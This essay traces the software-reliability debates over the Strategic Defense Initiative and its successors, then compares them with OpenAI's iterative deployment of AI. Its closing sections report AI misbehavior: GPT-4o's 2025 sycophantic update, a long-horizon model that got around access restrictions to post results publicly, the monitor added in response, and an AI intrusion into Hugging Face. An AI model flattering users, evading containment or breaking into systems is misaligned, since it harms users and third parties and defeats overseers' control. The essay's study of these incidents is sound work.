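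In *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Adams reported that analysts believed a programmer who corrects a known error has a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing another. At those rates, 1,000 corrections would create between 50 and 500 new errors. If p is the chance of a new error and testers find every error, removing the original 1,000 and all the new ones takes about 1,000/(1 − p) corrections, or between 1,053 and 2,000.

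So the process can end even at the worst rate. The harder condition to meet is that testers find every new error. Callers help a telephone company find its errors every day, but a missile defense would have no such users, and an error that appeared only in a large attack could survive many rounds of correction.

Adams gave another example of behavior that appears only at larger scale. The American military's worldwide command and control network handled messages adequately in routine use, but its performance fell sharply when operators connected more regional centers during an exercise. The Eastport panel had described the same danger in computers under heavy load. Making battle groups independent reduces this danger within each group, but not in the network that connects them.

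### The Heritage Foundation's reply

The best-developed public answer to the congressional study came from outside the government. In May 1989 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* by Robert Jarrell, an independent defense consultant. The paper argues for decentralization as an advocate and claims more than the Eastport panel had.

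Jarrell argued that critics assumed one unified software package in a command center on the ground. He said SDIO could instead spread small programs over many satellites and command centers, so that if one part failed the others would keep working. This was a fair answer to anyone still criticizing the Fletcher Report's example, but not to the congressional study he was criticizing. In that study, the Office of Technology Assessment had described a variable number of battle management computers, which SDIO might put on sensor, weapon or separate platforms. Some of the ground units might be mobile. Parnas had also told the Senate in 1985 that his criticisms covered decentralized designs.

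The claim that the other parts would keep working holds for accidents that affect one computer. Jarrell's main example was Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal for thousands of small interceptors that would operate largely on their own. If they all ran the same program, an error in it could disable thousands of them at once, even if they communicated very little. He did not address this possibility.

Jarrell also applied the panel's figure for wasted shots too broadly when he wrote that a defense with no coordination between weapons would need only 20 percent more weapons than a perfectly coordinated one. The panel's preliminary analysis covered only the choice of targets in the boost phase, and it counted shots, not weapons in orbit. Its members still wanted some coordination in midcourse, and had not calculated the effect of doing without it there.

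Jarrell collected estimates of software size from SDIO testimony, the pro-SDI George C. Marshall Institute, the press and private sources. These estimates are more useful because they show how much the size depends on what people count.

| Software | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| One Brilliant Pebbles interceptor | 100,000–200,000 |
| The whole Brilliant Pebbles system | 700,000 |
| SDI battle management, if decentralized | 4–6 million |
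| AEGIS | About 16 million |
| All software for a decentralized SDI | 20–40 million |
| Cheyenne Mountain, the air defense command center | More than 46 million |
| Long-distance telephone system | 50 million |
| SDI, in the highest estimates | About 100 million |

At 20 to 40 million lines, a decentralized SDI would be no larger than systems that already worked, which is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody could write so much code. But the highest estimates are about twice the size of the telephone system. Jarrell's figure for AEGIS also needs care, because it is eight times the roughly 2 million instructions that the earlier comparison with the Fletcher Report gave for AEGIS combat software. Either AEGIS had grown greatly or the two counts covered different things. Even the program for one interceptor would be at least 200 times as long as the programs people had proved correct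 by the time Parnas resigned.

Jarrell's best example of success was Delta 180, an SDIO experiment of September 1986 in which one spacecraft tracked, intercepted and destroyed a rocket by colliding with it. He reported that its software had about a million lines, took six months to write and worked perfectly the first time. This is evidence against any claim that new interception software must fail at first use. It is weak evidence of how often such software would succeed, because one success in one trial is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. SDIO also knew a good deal about the target because it had launched it.

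On testing, Jarrell argued that a program cannot distinguish simulated input from the input of a real attack, and that physical experiments would verify the simulations. The first point is correct, but experiments with American equipment cannot verify a guess about Soviet tactics.

He also thought that press reports had misread the word "significant" in the congressional study. He said it was a statistician's term and did not mean that failure was likely. He was right that the agency had not predicted failure. But statisticians use "significant" for a result that chance would rarely produce, and the agency had explained plainly that it was using the word in a different sense.

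His most interesting charge was that critics applied a double standard. The United States had never launched a full nuclear attack to see whether its missiles worked, yet it relied on them. The Eastport panel had made the same comparison more cautiously. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the defense is for. A nuclear arsenal can deter an attack even if a fifth of its missiles fail, and the same tolerance is reasonable for a defense that only adds to the attacker's doubts. A defense that replaces the arsenal must meet a higher standard because no arsenal would remain to deter an attack if the defense failed.

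### How good a defense had to be

By the end of the decade, both sides expected errors in any program of this size and accepted that only a war could test the whole defense. According to Adams, they also agreed on the need for a specific battle management architecture before development began, a dedicated national test bed and a software center for strategic defense, though the Eastport panel had not wanted one test facility to have a monopoly. The Office of Technology Assessment found broad agreement among technical experts that much of SDI's research was in the national interest. The experts disagreed about whether it belonged in a program aimed at an early deployment decision.

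They also still disagreed about the defense's goal. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite*, an article for German computer scientists, Parnas (1987) recalled being told when he joined the panel that SDI would make nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete and end people's fear of them. Adams reported that Parnas thought this goal required eliminating both superpowers' nuclear arsenals, while Cohen considered any progress toward a missile defense a major accomplishment.

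SDIO denied that it had ever promised a leakproof shield against an unlimited Soviet attack. Its director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, told the Office of Technology Assessment in July 1987 that President Reagan had not embraced that goal either. SDIO planned to deploy the defense in three phases. The first would only reduce Soviet planners' confidence in the outcome of an attack, and the second would prevent them from destroying many military targets. But the third would "eliminate the threat posed by nuclear ballistic missiles".

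The difference matters greatly for the software. Suppose the enemy launches 10,000 warheads and a software failure reduces the defense's performance to 90 percent below what was expected, the agency's threshold for a catastrophe.

| Share the defense should stop | Warheads that get through if it works | Warheads that get through after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| 99% | 100 | 9,010 |

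With the modest defense, the country faces destruction whether the defense works or fails, so its safety depends on the attack never happening. The defense does its job if it helps deter an attack, even if it would have failed to stop one. If the ambitious defense fails, about 9,000 warheads get through instead of 100, and a government that had given up its missiles in the meantime would also have lost its means of deterring the attack.

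Phased deployment would take the country from the first row toward the second. SDIO thought it could commit itself to the first phase with only a partial understanding of the later ones and reasonable estimates that the later systems would be available when needed. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a rational government could make this commitment only if it believed the remaining technical problems would be solved, was willing to accept a defense that became less effective as Soviet missiles improved, or expected the Soviet Union to join in reducing offensive weapons.

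The first of these beliefs is the most doubtful for the software. Engineers operating an early defense would learn that its satellites kept working and that its programs handled routine data and simulated attacks. But if the defense deterred an attack, it would never fight the battle that could show whether the software could be given the greater trust that the later phases required.

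## What missile defense programs did with the advice, 1987–2026

SDIO adopted much of the Eastport panel's advice about simulation, at least on paper, but its first design for a complete defense ignored the panel's advice about coordination. The panel's ideas were still circulating in 1989. *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation* (Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues, 1989), a study for SDIO by the Institute for Defense Analyses, reported that designers were examining loosely coupled, decentralized systems because these might reduce the testing problem "to a manageable level". The study also recommended that planners check whether each system requirement could be tested, much as the panel had made testability a criterion for choosing a design.

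Youngblut and colleagues were less confident about the tests. They wrote that nobody can test reliability into software, and that the technology for testing large, distributed, real-time systems was "still in its infancy". Testers had a well-developed theory for programs that carry out one step after another, based on mapping the possible paths through the code, but nothing as solid for programs that run at the same time on several computers. This is a problem for the panel's argument, because a decentralized defense consists of hundreds of such programs.

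### The centralized design of 1988

In September 1987, the Pentagon approved the first phase of a missile defense for demonstration and validation, a stage meant to show that the system was feasible before full-scale development began. The 1988 design had two kinds of sensor satellite, orbiting carriers loaded with interceptors, two ground-based sensor systems, ground-based interceptors and a command center. Congress's auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), examined the design in *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990).

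The Office of Technology Assessment's description had shown that the parts depended heavily on one another. The two kinds of sensor satellite would combine their tracks and send them to the ground-based weapons. The carriers needed instructions from the ground and data from other satellites, and the command center would bring command information together. By some estimates, the software could reach 40 to 100 million lines.

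This was what the panel called tight coordination, and it made changes expensive. GAO pointed out that if SDIO changed the role of the tracking satellites, the modeling and simulation already done would be useless because the interfaces and data paths would be different. The panel had recommended an open system to avoid this problem.

### The National Test Bed

In 1988, as Adams reported, SDIO organized the National Test Bed, a network of test sites with its hub in Colorado Springs. A task force decided that year that a single test environment for the whole defense would be too complex a starting point. SDIO therefore planned separate test beds for tracking, communications, war games and the command center, and a fifth, the System Simulator, for the defense as a whole. Detailed results from the other four would make the System Simulator more accurate.

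The panel had asked for several simulators so that engineers could compare their results. SDIO planned several, but most of its test beds covered different parts of the problem, which limited their use for checking one another.

SDIO also paid for a common way to describe designs. *Strategic Defense Initiative Architecture Dataflow Modeling Technique, Version 1.5*, a report by the Institute for Defense Analyses from the late 1980s, defines a formal notation based on Ada, the Pentagon's standard programming language. Engineers could use it to describe the structure and behavior of a proposed defense, check that its interfaces were consistent, and run the description in a simulator. Ada requires programmers to declare what kind of data each part of a program sends and receives, so a compiler can reject a design in which a sensor sends a position to a program that expects a count. The compiler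 can't check whether the position is right or whether the object there is a warhead.

In-line testing, the panel's best answer to Parnas, did not go as well. SDIO at first required real-time tests of the whole system, with prototype hardware, actual software and human operators, before the president was to decide in 1993 whether to deploy it. By 1990 it had dropped this requirement. The System Simulator would contain only software models of the sensors and weapons, and the test command center would not be connected to real ones. Nobody would have tested the communication network in real time before the decision. SDIO's chief engineer for the first phase did not expect detailed requirements for all its parts until 1994 or 1995, so the models available in 1993 would represent equipment not yet fully specified.

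One reason was that Congress had cut SDIO's 1990 budget request by a fifth. SDIO had also concluded that the test framework it first wanted would be very complex to build. Its officials said they could still support a presidential decision, though at increased risk. GAO thought a decision to deploy in 1993 would be "premature and fraught with high risk". Under SDIO's revised schedule, the president would have had to decide without the confirmation the panel had expected from simulation.

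### Brilliant Pebbles

In January 1990 SDIO replaced the orbiting carriers with Brilliant Pebbles, several thousand small interceptors that would circle the Earth separately. Each would have its own sensors and computer. Once a commander switched the system on, a pebble could detect a missile, select it as a target and steer into its path without help from the ground or other satellites. Losing one pebble would have little effect on the system. SDIO expected the change to reduce the cost of the first phase from $87 billion to $69.6 billion, though GAO was not sure the lower figure included all the costs.

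Brilliant Pebbles was the closest SDIO came to the panel's design. The panel had leaned toward many small platforms that would choose their boost-phase targets from local data. Brilliant Pebbles went further by letting a single interceptor fight alone, whereas the panel had proposed a battle group whose satellites combined their views. Without those combined views, a lone interceptor would have a less accurate track of its target.

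The pebbles still required some coordination. A message from the ground would go to whichever pebble was in range, then pass from neighbor to neighbor until it reached them all. SDIO estimated that this would take a few seconds. The pebbles also needed permission to fire, and in SDIO's simulations, the longer permission took to arrive, the fewer missiles they destroyed. Each pebble could choose its target using its own sensor data and its information about the positions of nearby pebbles, which might keep two of them from chasing the same missile. To do this, it had to give every missile in view a unique label and keep each label on the right missile as the missiles moved. Contractors were still working on this problem in 1992.

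In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed SDI's mission to defending against limited attacks, including accidental and unauthorized launches. For the new mission, contractors proposed between 700 and slightly more than 1,000 Brilliant Pebbles interceptors, orbiting at about 400 kilometers.

### What the simulations assumed

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to examine SDIO's estimates of how well the pebbles would work. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (March 1992) explains that all the estimates came from computer simulations.

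| Simulated attack | Missiles intercepted |
|---|---|
| Iraq's launches in the 1991 Gulf War (79 launches) | About 69 |
| Intermediate-range missiles fired by Libya at Britain | All |
| A limited Soviet attack with land-based missiles | Most |
| Missiles from a submarine off the US coast | Almost two-thirds |

These results depended on the assumption that the pebbles would perform as specified. The director of one SDIO study told GAO that the pebbles in his group's simulations detected, tracked and hit their targets perfectly, so the results were the best anyone could expect. Many simulations also assumed perfect communications.

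Others gave each pebble an 80 or 90 percent chance of destroying its target. GAO showed how easily such a figure could be too high. A pebble has to succeed at several steps, such as detecting, tracking, hitting and destroying the missile. If there are five steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If two pebbles attack each of 100 missiles and fail independently, about one missile gets through when each pebble has a 90 percent chance of success, and about 17 get through when that chance is 59 percent. One contractor told GAO that his figure left out hardware failures.

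In 1987 an internal SDIO team examined ten of the organization's simulations, including some that SDIO later used for Brilliant Pebbles. The team found none completely acceptable as a general evaluation tool, and advised that simulation predictions were not credible enough to be the sole basis for program decisions. SDIO then paid for independent reviews of the kind the panel had recommended, in which outsiders checked a simulation's concepts, data and limits. It suspended the reviews in fiscal year 1991 because money was short and the design was changing too fast for detailed checks.

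Instead of conducting these reviews, SDIO and its contractors compared the results of different groups' simulations. These comparisons could not expose a mistaken assumption that all the groups shared. SDIO planned a better arrangement for 1993, in which each of the two Brilliant Pebbles contractors would install a simulation at the test facility in Colorado and SDIO would build a third, more detailed one for comparison.

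As a warning, GAO described a simulation of the Boeing 767, a much better understood machine. After a 767 crashed in Thailand in May 1991, investigators used a flight simulator to reproduce the effects of a thrust reverser opening in flight. In the simulator, a pilot could keep control. Wind tunnel data later showed that the simulator's software was wrong, and after engineers corrected it, the simulated aircraft rolled onto its back and dived before anyone could react. Unlike Boeing's engineers, who had real aircraft to measure, SDIO did not yet have a working Brilliant Pebbles interceptor.

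The Defense Department generally agreed with GAO's account but replied that incomplete data did not make simulations less useful, because engineers would replace assumptions with measurements as tests went on. This is a fair defense of using simulation as a design tool, and GAO accepted it on those terms. The department also argued that some assumptions reflected validated operational requirements. This argument is weaker, because requiring an interceptor to perform a certain way is not evidence that it will.

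The physical tests were still too preliminary to settle much. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) had already warned that SDIO would be paying contractors to improve the Brilliant Pebbles interceptors before the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had fully demonstrated that the concept worked. In September 1992 GAO added that SDIO had overstated some of its claims about seven early interceptor flight tests, not all of which involved Brilliant Pebbles.

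### Why the cancellation settled nothing

In May 1993 the Secretary of Defense announced the "end of the Star Wars era". He renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to defenses against shorter-range missiles in regional wars. GAO reported that Brilliant Pebbles, a weapon the Pentagon had intended to buy, became a research project with less money. In practice this ended the plan to put the pebbles into orbit. GAO also reported that SDI had cost more than $30 billion by then.

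Testing the panel's inference from a few units to hundreds would have required enough working units to compare the prediction with the result. As of March 1992, nobody had built and tested a complete operational pebble or observed a group of them responding to the same attack. The program ended because the government's priorities had changed, not because its software had failed or passed such a test, so neither the panel's supporters nor Parnas's can cite Brilliant Pebbles as evidence for their side.

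The history does show a practical weakness in the panel's plan, which depended on thorough simulation before the decision to deploy. When money and time ran short, SDIO postponed the integrated tests and suspended the independent reviews but kept the decision date. A better-run program might have done otherwise, but an organization that wants to deploy a system will often be tempted to cut back on gathering evidence that could delay it.

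### The ground-based defense

The United States eventually deployed a much smaller national missile defense. Starting in 2004, the Pentagon put interceptors in silos in Alaska and California to stop a few warheads from a country such as North Korea. This system, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, attacks warheads while they coast through space. The Pentagon added interceptors and modified them in stages while testing continued.

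By the end of 2023 the interceptors had hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 tests. Each test used a single attacking missile, which the Pentagon itself had supplied and launched. With so few tests, the success rate can't be estimated precisely. Twelve hits in 20, for instance, would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 percent.

Commanders can compensate for misses by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of hitting and they fail independently, four will destroy a warhead 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.4⁴). But suppose a shared fault makes every interceptor miss in one battle out of five, and each has a 75 percent chance of hitting in the other four. A single interceptor still hits 60 percent of the time, but four succeed only about 80 percent of the time, and firing more cannot raise the success rate above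 80 percent.

Interceptors have shared faults. When a new model missed its target in December 2010, the Missile Defense Agency, SDIO's eventual successor, traced the failure to vibration in the guidance unit. The model did not hit a target until 2014. Deploying in stages let the agency find and correct the fault, but interceptors already in silos shared it and were on duty in the meantime.

The ground-based defense shows that people can write software that tracks a warhead through space and guides an interceptor into it. But Parnas's case against SDI rested on properties that this system only partly shares. The agency can stage a reasonably realistic attack by one missile, fix what goes wrong and try again, which nobody could do for the massive attack that SDI was meant to face. The smaller defense also has no boost-phase weapons to coordinate in orbit, and its peak load is easier to estimate.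 Its designers still have to plan for enemy decoys they have never seen.

The United States has also kept its nuclear arsenal, so a limited defense can be acceptable with a success rate that would be intolerable in Reagan's shield. If such a defense works well enough for its purpose, that is consistent with what both sides argued in 1985.

### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived plans for a larger missile defense with an executive order on 27 January 2025. The program, Golden Dome, is meant to protect the country from ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles with sensors and interceptors on the ground and in space. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that he expected an operational capability in the summer of 2028, according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*. The full system is due in 2035.

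The first stage may be modest. Guetlein said it would focus on "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", and Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests it could largely be the existing ground-based system with some additions. If so, success in 2028 would be little evidence that the version planned for 2035 would work, just as success in the first phase of SDI would have been little evidence that the third would.

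**Command and control.** Guetlein has described the command-and-control software as the program's "secret sauce". It has to connect systems that "were never meant to be integrated", according to a remark reported by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (Defense Daily, 2026) reports that he has also called it a "glue layer" on top of the services' existing command systems. The Fletcher Report had warned against adding command and communications after the weapons, but Guetlein has little choice, because the weapons already exist and replacing them all would take far longer. Nine companies with separate contracts are developing the software, and the military requires an open architecture, as the Eastport panel had recommended.

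**Decentralization.** Golden Dome's vice director, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said in August 2026 that the architecture was "absolutely based on disaggregation" (DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026)). Officials seem to mean something different by this than the panel meant by decentralization. Air defense units now come as packages, each with its own sensor, interceptors and command system. Lieutenant General John Rafferty said in Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) that Golden Dome would let commanders combine "any sensor, best shooter, right C2" from across the country.

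A package that can operate alone is close to the panel's battle group. An interceptor that fires on data from a distant radar, under orders from a third location, depends more on the network than before. But this arrangement lets commanders use the best-placed interceptor and waste fewer shots. The design's robustness depends on what happens when the network fails. If every battery can fall back on its own radar and command system, the coordination is loose in the panel's sense. Outsiders can't check this, because the Pentagon has kept the architecture secret. Guetlein says publishing it would help the country's adversaries.

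**Automation and AI.** In April 2026 a deputy operations director of North American Aerospace Defense Command called for an automated network to detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said that Golden Dome's open design was meant to bring in artificial intelligence. In February, Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, had also talked about automating the network that links sensors to weapons (Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026)). An operator could not catch an error in a response that takes milliseconds, so confidence in the software would have to come from earlier tests.

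Guetlein planned "incremental demonstrations" of the network every six months (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*). He reported successful tests of the command-and-control system in December 2025 and the summer of 2026. Gibson said the first large tests covered longer ranges than any before and used new links between sensors and weapons. He wanted later tests to be bigger and more complex so the program could "learn where failure is".

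This is sounder than SDIO's plan to decide on deployment before any integrated real-time test. But the public has only the officials' word for the results, and can't judge what a pass means without knowing what would have counted as a failure. Holmes said in November 2026 that the system had "passed with flying colors", and DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details of the tests have been hard to obtain.

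There is some evidence that the program drops contractors that perform poorly. At the end of November 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had removed SpaceX and two other companies from the group writing software to control armed satellites, because they had performed too poorly at the first milestone (trend.at's *SpaceX scheidet bei Software-Auftrag für Raketenabwehr aus* (2026)). According to Interfax-Ukraine's account of the same report, the milestone included performance tests of basic software and engines, and SpaceX is still involved in other Golden Dome software. The Eastport panel had also wanted competing prototypes. Competition can show which contractor's software is better, but not whether the best software is good enough for a war.

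Much of the public scrutiny has been about money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years, compared with Guetlein's $185 billion. Guetlein replied that the estimate did not reflect what his office was building. Senate appropriators have asked for an independent cost estimate. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* calls the networking of sensors and interceptors a critical challenge. The Pentagon's earlier attempt to connect sensors and weapons around the world, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, has proved difficult and remains unfinished. Sean Gainey, a retired general who commanded the Army's missile defense forces, favors open systems that the military can keep improving through software, but he warned in October 2026 that they are harder to maintain and to protect against cyberattack (MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies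 Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*).

A cost estimate doesn't show whether the software can be trusted. For SDI, GAO compared the tests SDIO had originally required with those it still intended to run, and published the difference three years before the planned deployment decision. Golden Dome's first capability is due in less than two years, and secrecy about its design and tests makes a similar comparison hard to publish.

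## Iterative deployment of AI: the argument and its record, 2019–2026

People use AI systems every day, which gives AI developers an advantage that SDIO lacked. Iterative deployment means releasing gradually stronger AI systems and using what developers learn from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has explained the idea in public statements since 2019. Much of the evidence for and against the idea comes from OpenAI's own products and accidents.

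### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, so withholding the model would mainly gain time.

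In May OpenAI began to call the plan "staged release". It would publish larger versions one after another, so people could study each before the next arrived. It published a version with about 350 million parameters and gave the two larger ones to selected partners. Other groups were catching up. According to a timeline OpenAI published after six months, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute had built a similar model, GROVER, and were also withholding its largest versions.

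OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged it could not know of every threat. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with about 350 million parameters scored 6.07, the next largest 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

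GPT-2's staged release is a limited precedent for what came later. OpenAI had trained the largest version before it released the smallest, and its partners could test the largest directly, so nobody had to predict the behavior of a system that did not yet exist. OpenAI also published the model itself, which it could not recall once thousands of people had downloaded it, so releasing it in stages was the only way to keep a chance to react. Later OpenAI ran its main models on its own computers, where it could change or withdraw them after release.

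### From an experiment to a principle

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) set out a general plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from running them, through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very difficult to plan without experience. It also argued that a gradual transition would let people and governments adapt while the stakes were relatively low. OpenAI aimed to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios, a phrase that also describes SDI well.

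OpenAI said its plan depended on new methods of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), tests to show when existing methods were failing, and faster progress in safety relative to capability. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say what observation would show this. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the statement to an imaginary promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison fits the promise to change course later but is unfair to the parts of the plan that applied immediately.

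In March 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* connected iterative deployment to a theory of how AI develops. The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, in which case the only way to prepare would be to treat weak systems with "outsized caution", as it had done with GPT-2. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought developers could best make each one safe by studying the one before it.

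Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and one of the people behind the GPT-2 release, disputed this history. According to The Decoder, he said GPT-2's gradual release had already been iterative. Fortune (2025) reported his larger objection, that the new account tilted OpenAI toward releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Developers can learn what went wrong with a system from its use, but that does not settle who bears the burden of proof, or what they must prove, before the next release.

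The company also qualified its theory, writing that insights from earlier models or different training methods were "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It said it might limit risky models to trusted users or test them only in secure settings. In his commentary *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the statement strong given its assumptions, but he rejected several of them.

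### The argument in 2026

In April, Altman restated OpenAI's aims in *Our principles* (2026). TechRadar's headline, *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* (2026), came from his description of how the company would proceed. In July, OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so developers must combine tests with limited use, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model.

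Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended iterative deployment again on 18 November, after a series of serious incidents. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the *New York Times*, he described the incidents as lessons and said the only way OpenAI knew of making the technology safe was to expose it to reality. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that he said at the same event that it would be "very bad" if the companies treated the next four years like the last four.

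OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared on 30 November and put more emphasis on what must happen before the next system is built. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

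OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, along with other evaluations. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that come next in a text, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. On one test in 2019, GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with a previous record of 99 and about 1 to 2 for people.

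Companies could use perplexity to judge when a model has reached an agreed level of strength, but not whether they can monitor it, so they would still need a separate standard for the safeguards. Still, the November proposal partly answers Brundage's objection, because it would require developers to show they are ready before proceeding.

### Four premises

For iterative deployment to make a series of increasingly powerful systems safe, four things have to be true:

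1. **Early failures are affordable.** Dangerous kinds of behavior show up in weaker systems, while the damage is still small.
2. **Developers notice them.** Someone sees the failure, understands it and reports it in time.
3. **Repairs carry over.** What fixes one system also works on stronger ones, or at least shows developers how to fix them.
4. **Developers can stop.** They can withdraw a model or delay the next one, and they do so when the evidence calls for it.

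OpenAI did not list these premises itself, but each has a basis in its statements. The premises also depend on one another. If a failure takes two months to discover and two more to repair, a developer that starts training a new model every three months will begin the next one before it has repaired the last.

### Where AI developers have the better argument

Parnas held that software becomes reliable only through use and correction, and SDI could have neither before a war. OpenAI's claim that developers must test systems in the real world, "beyond laboratory experiments", is close to his view. The Eastport panel had to rely on simulated attacks invented by its own side. A chatbot receives requests from real people, including some trying to make it misbehave, and its developers can change it the same week.

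The amount of use also matters. If a model fails badly in one conversation out of a million, a test of 3,000 conversations has only a 0.3 percent chance of including a failure, while 3 million conversations have a 95 percent chance. In spring 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If each had only one conversation a week, they would produce 3 million in about an hour. No test program could match that volume for finding failures that users can recognize.

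The argument loses this advantage when developers use experience with one system to predict the behavior of a stronger one. The Eastport panel wanted to infer the behavior of a whole defense from a few battle groups, and it conceded that a much larger system could bring new kinds of problems. AI developers make a similar inference across generations of models. Millions of conversations with today's model are a large sample of how people use it, but they include no examples of what only its successor can do.

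SDIO's plan to deploy a missile defense in phases had the same weakness. AI developers are better placed because each of their systems gets real use, but they still have to decide whether to trust the next system before it has been used.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users complained publicly within days, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

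In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks. Its standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the influence of the training signal that kept flattery in check.

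The episode supports iteration. The failure was obvious, OpenAI reversed it within days, and the company made a test from the experience. When it introduced GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. By OpenAI's own measurement, at least, a lesson from one model helped with the next.

But the update also reached all of ChatGPT's users at once. They were talking to copies of the same program, so they all met the same fault, as the AT&T switches did in 1990. A model that validates every belief can do serious harm in three days to someone in a mental health crisis. The trial was also a poor safeguard against flattery, since people tend to approve of it. A model that misled its users skillfully would probably do even better in such a trial, and nobody would complain afterward.

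### A lesson from limited use

OpenAI's best case for iteration concerned a model it had not released to the public. The model could work alone for long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company allowed its staff limited, monitored use of the model.

The model kept trying when it met obstacles, including the limits meant to contain it. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a public post. The model got around the restrictions on outside access to follow the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behavior.

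OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that assesses a whole series of actions rather than each one separately. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously taken unwanted actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

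This is close to how iterative deployment is supposed to work, and much better than finding the same problems after a public release. But the replay is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it mainly tested whether the new safeguards could handle failures OpenAI already knew about, and the model may not have attempted the same actions the second time.

The case also gives a reason to doubt that experience with earlier models applies to later ones. Similar restrictions had stopped previous models, but partly because those models gave up easily. The restrictions were not sufficient on their own. A weaker system can behave safely just because it is not yet able to do otherwise, and its record is then little evidence of how its successor will behave.

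OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method. Several later records built on it, and another company's AI model used it in its own submission. This did no harm because the method was only a better way to train a small language model. If the information had been more dangerous, stopping the model afterward would not have undone the damage.

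### Hugging Face and the failures found late

On 21 July, the day after publishing that account, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, described an attack that lasted a weekend and involved more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI's announcement and reported it to law enforcement.

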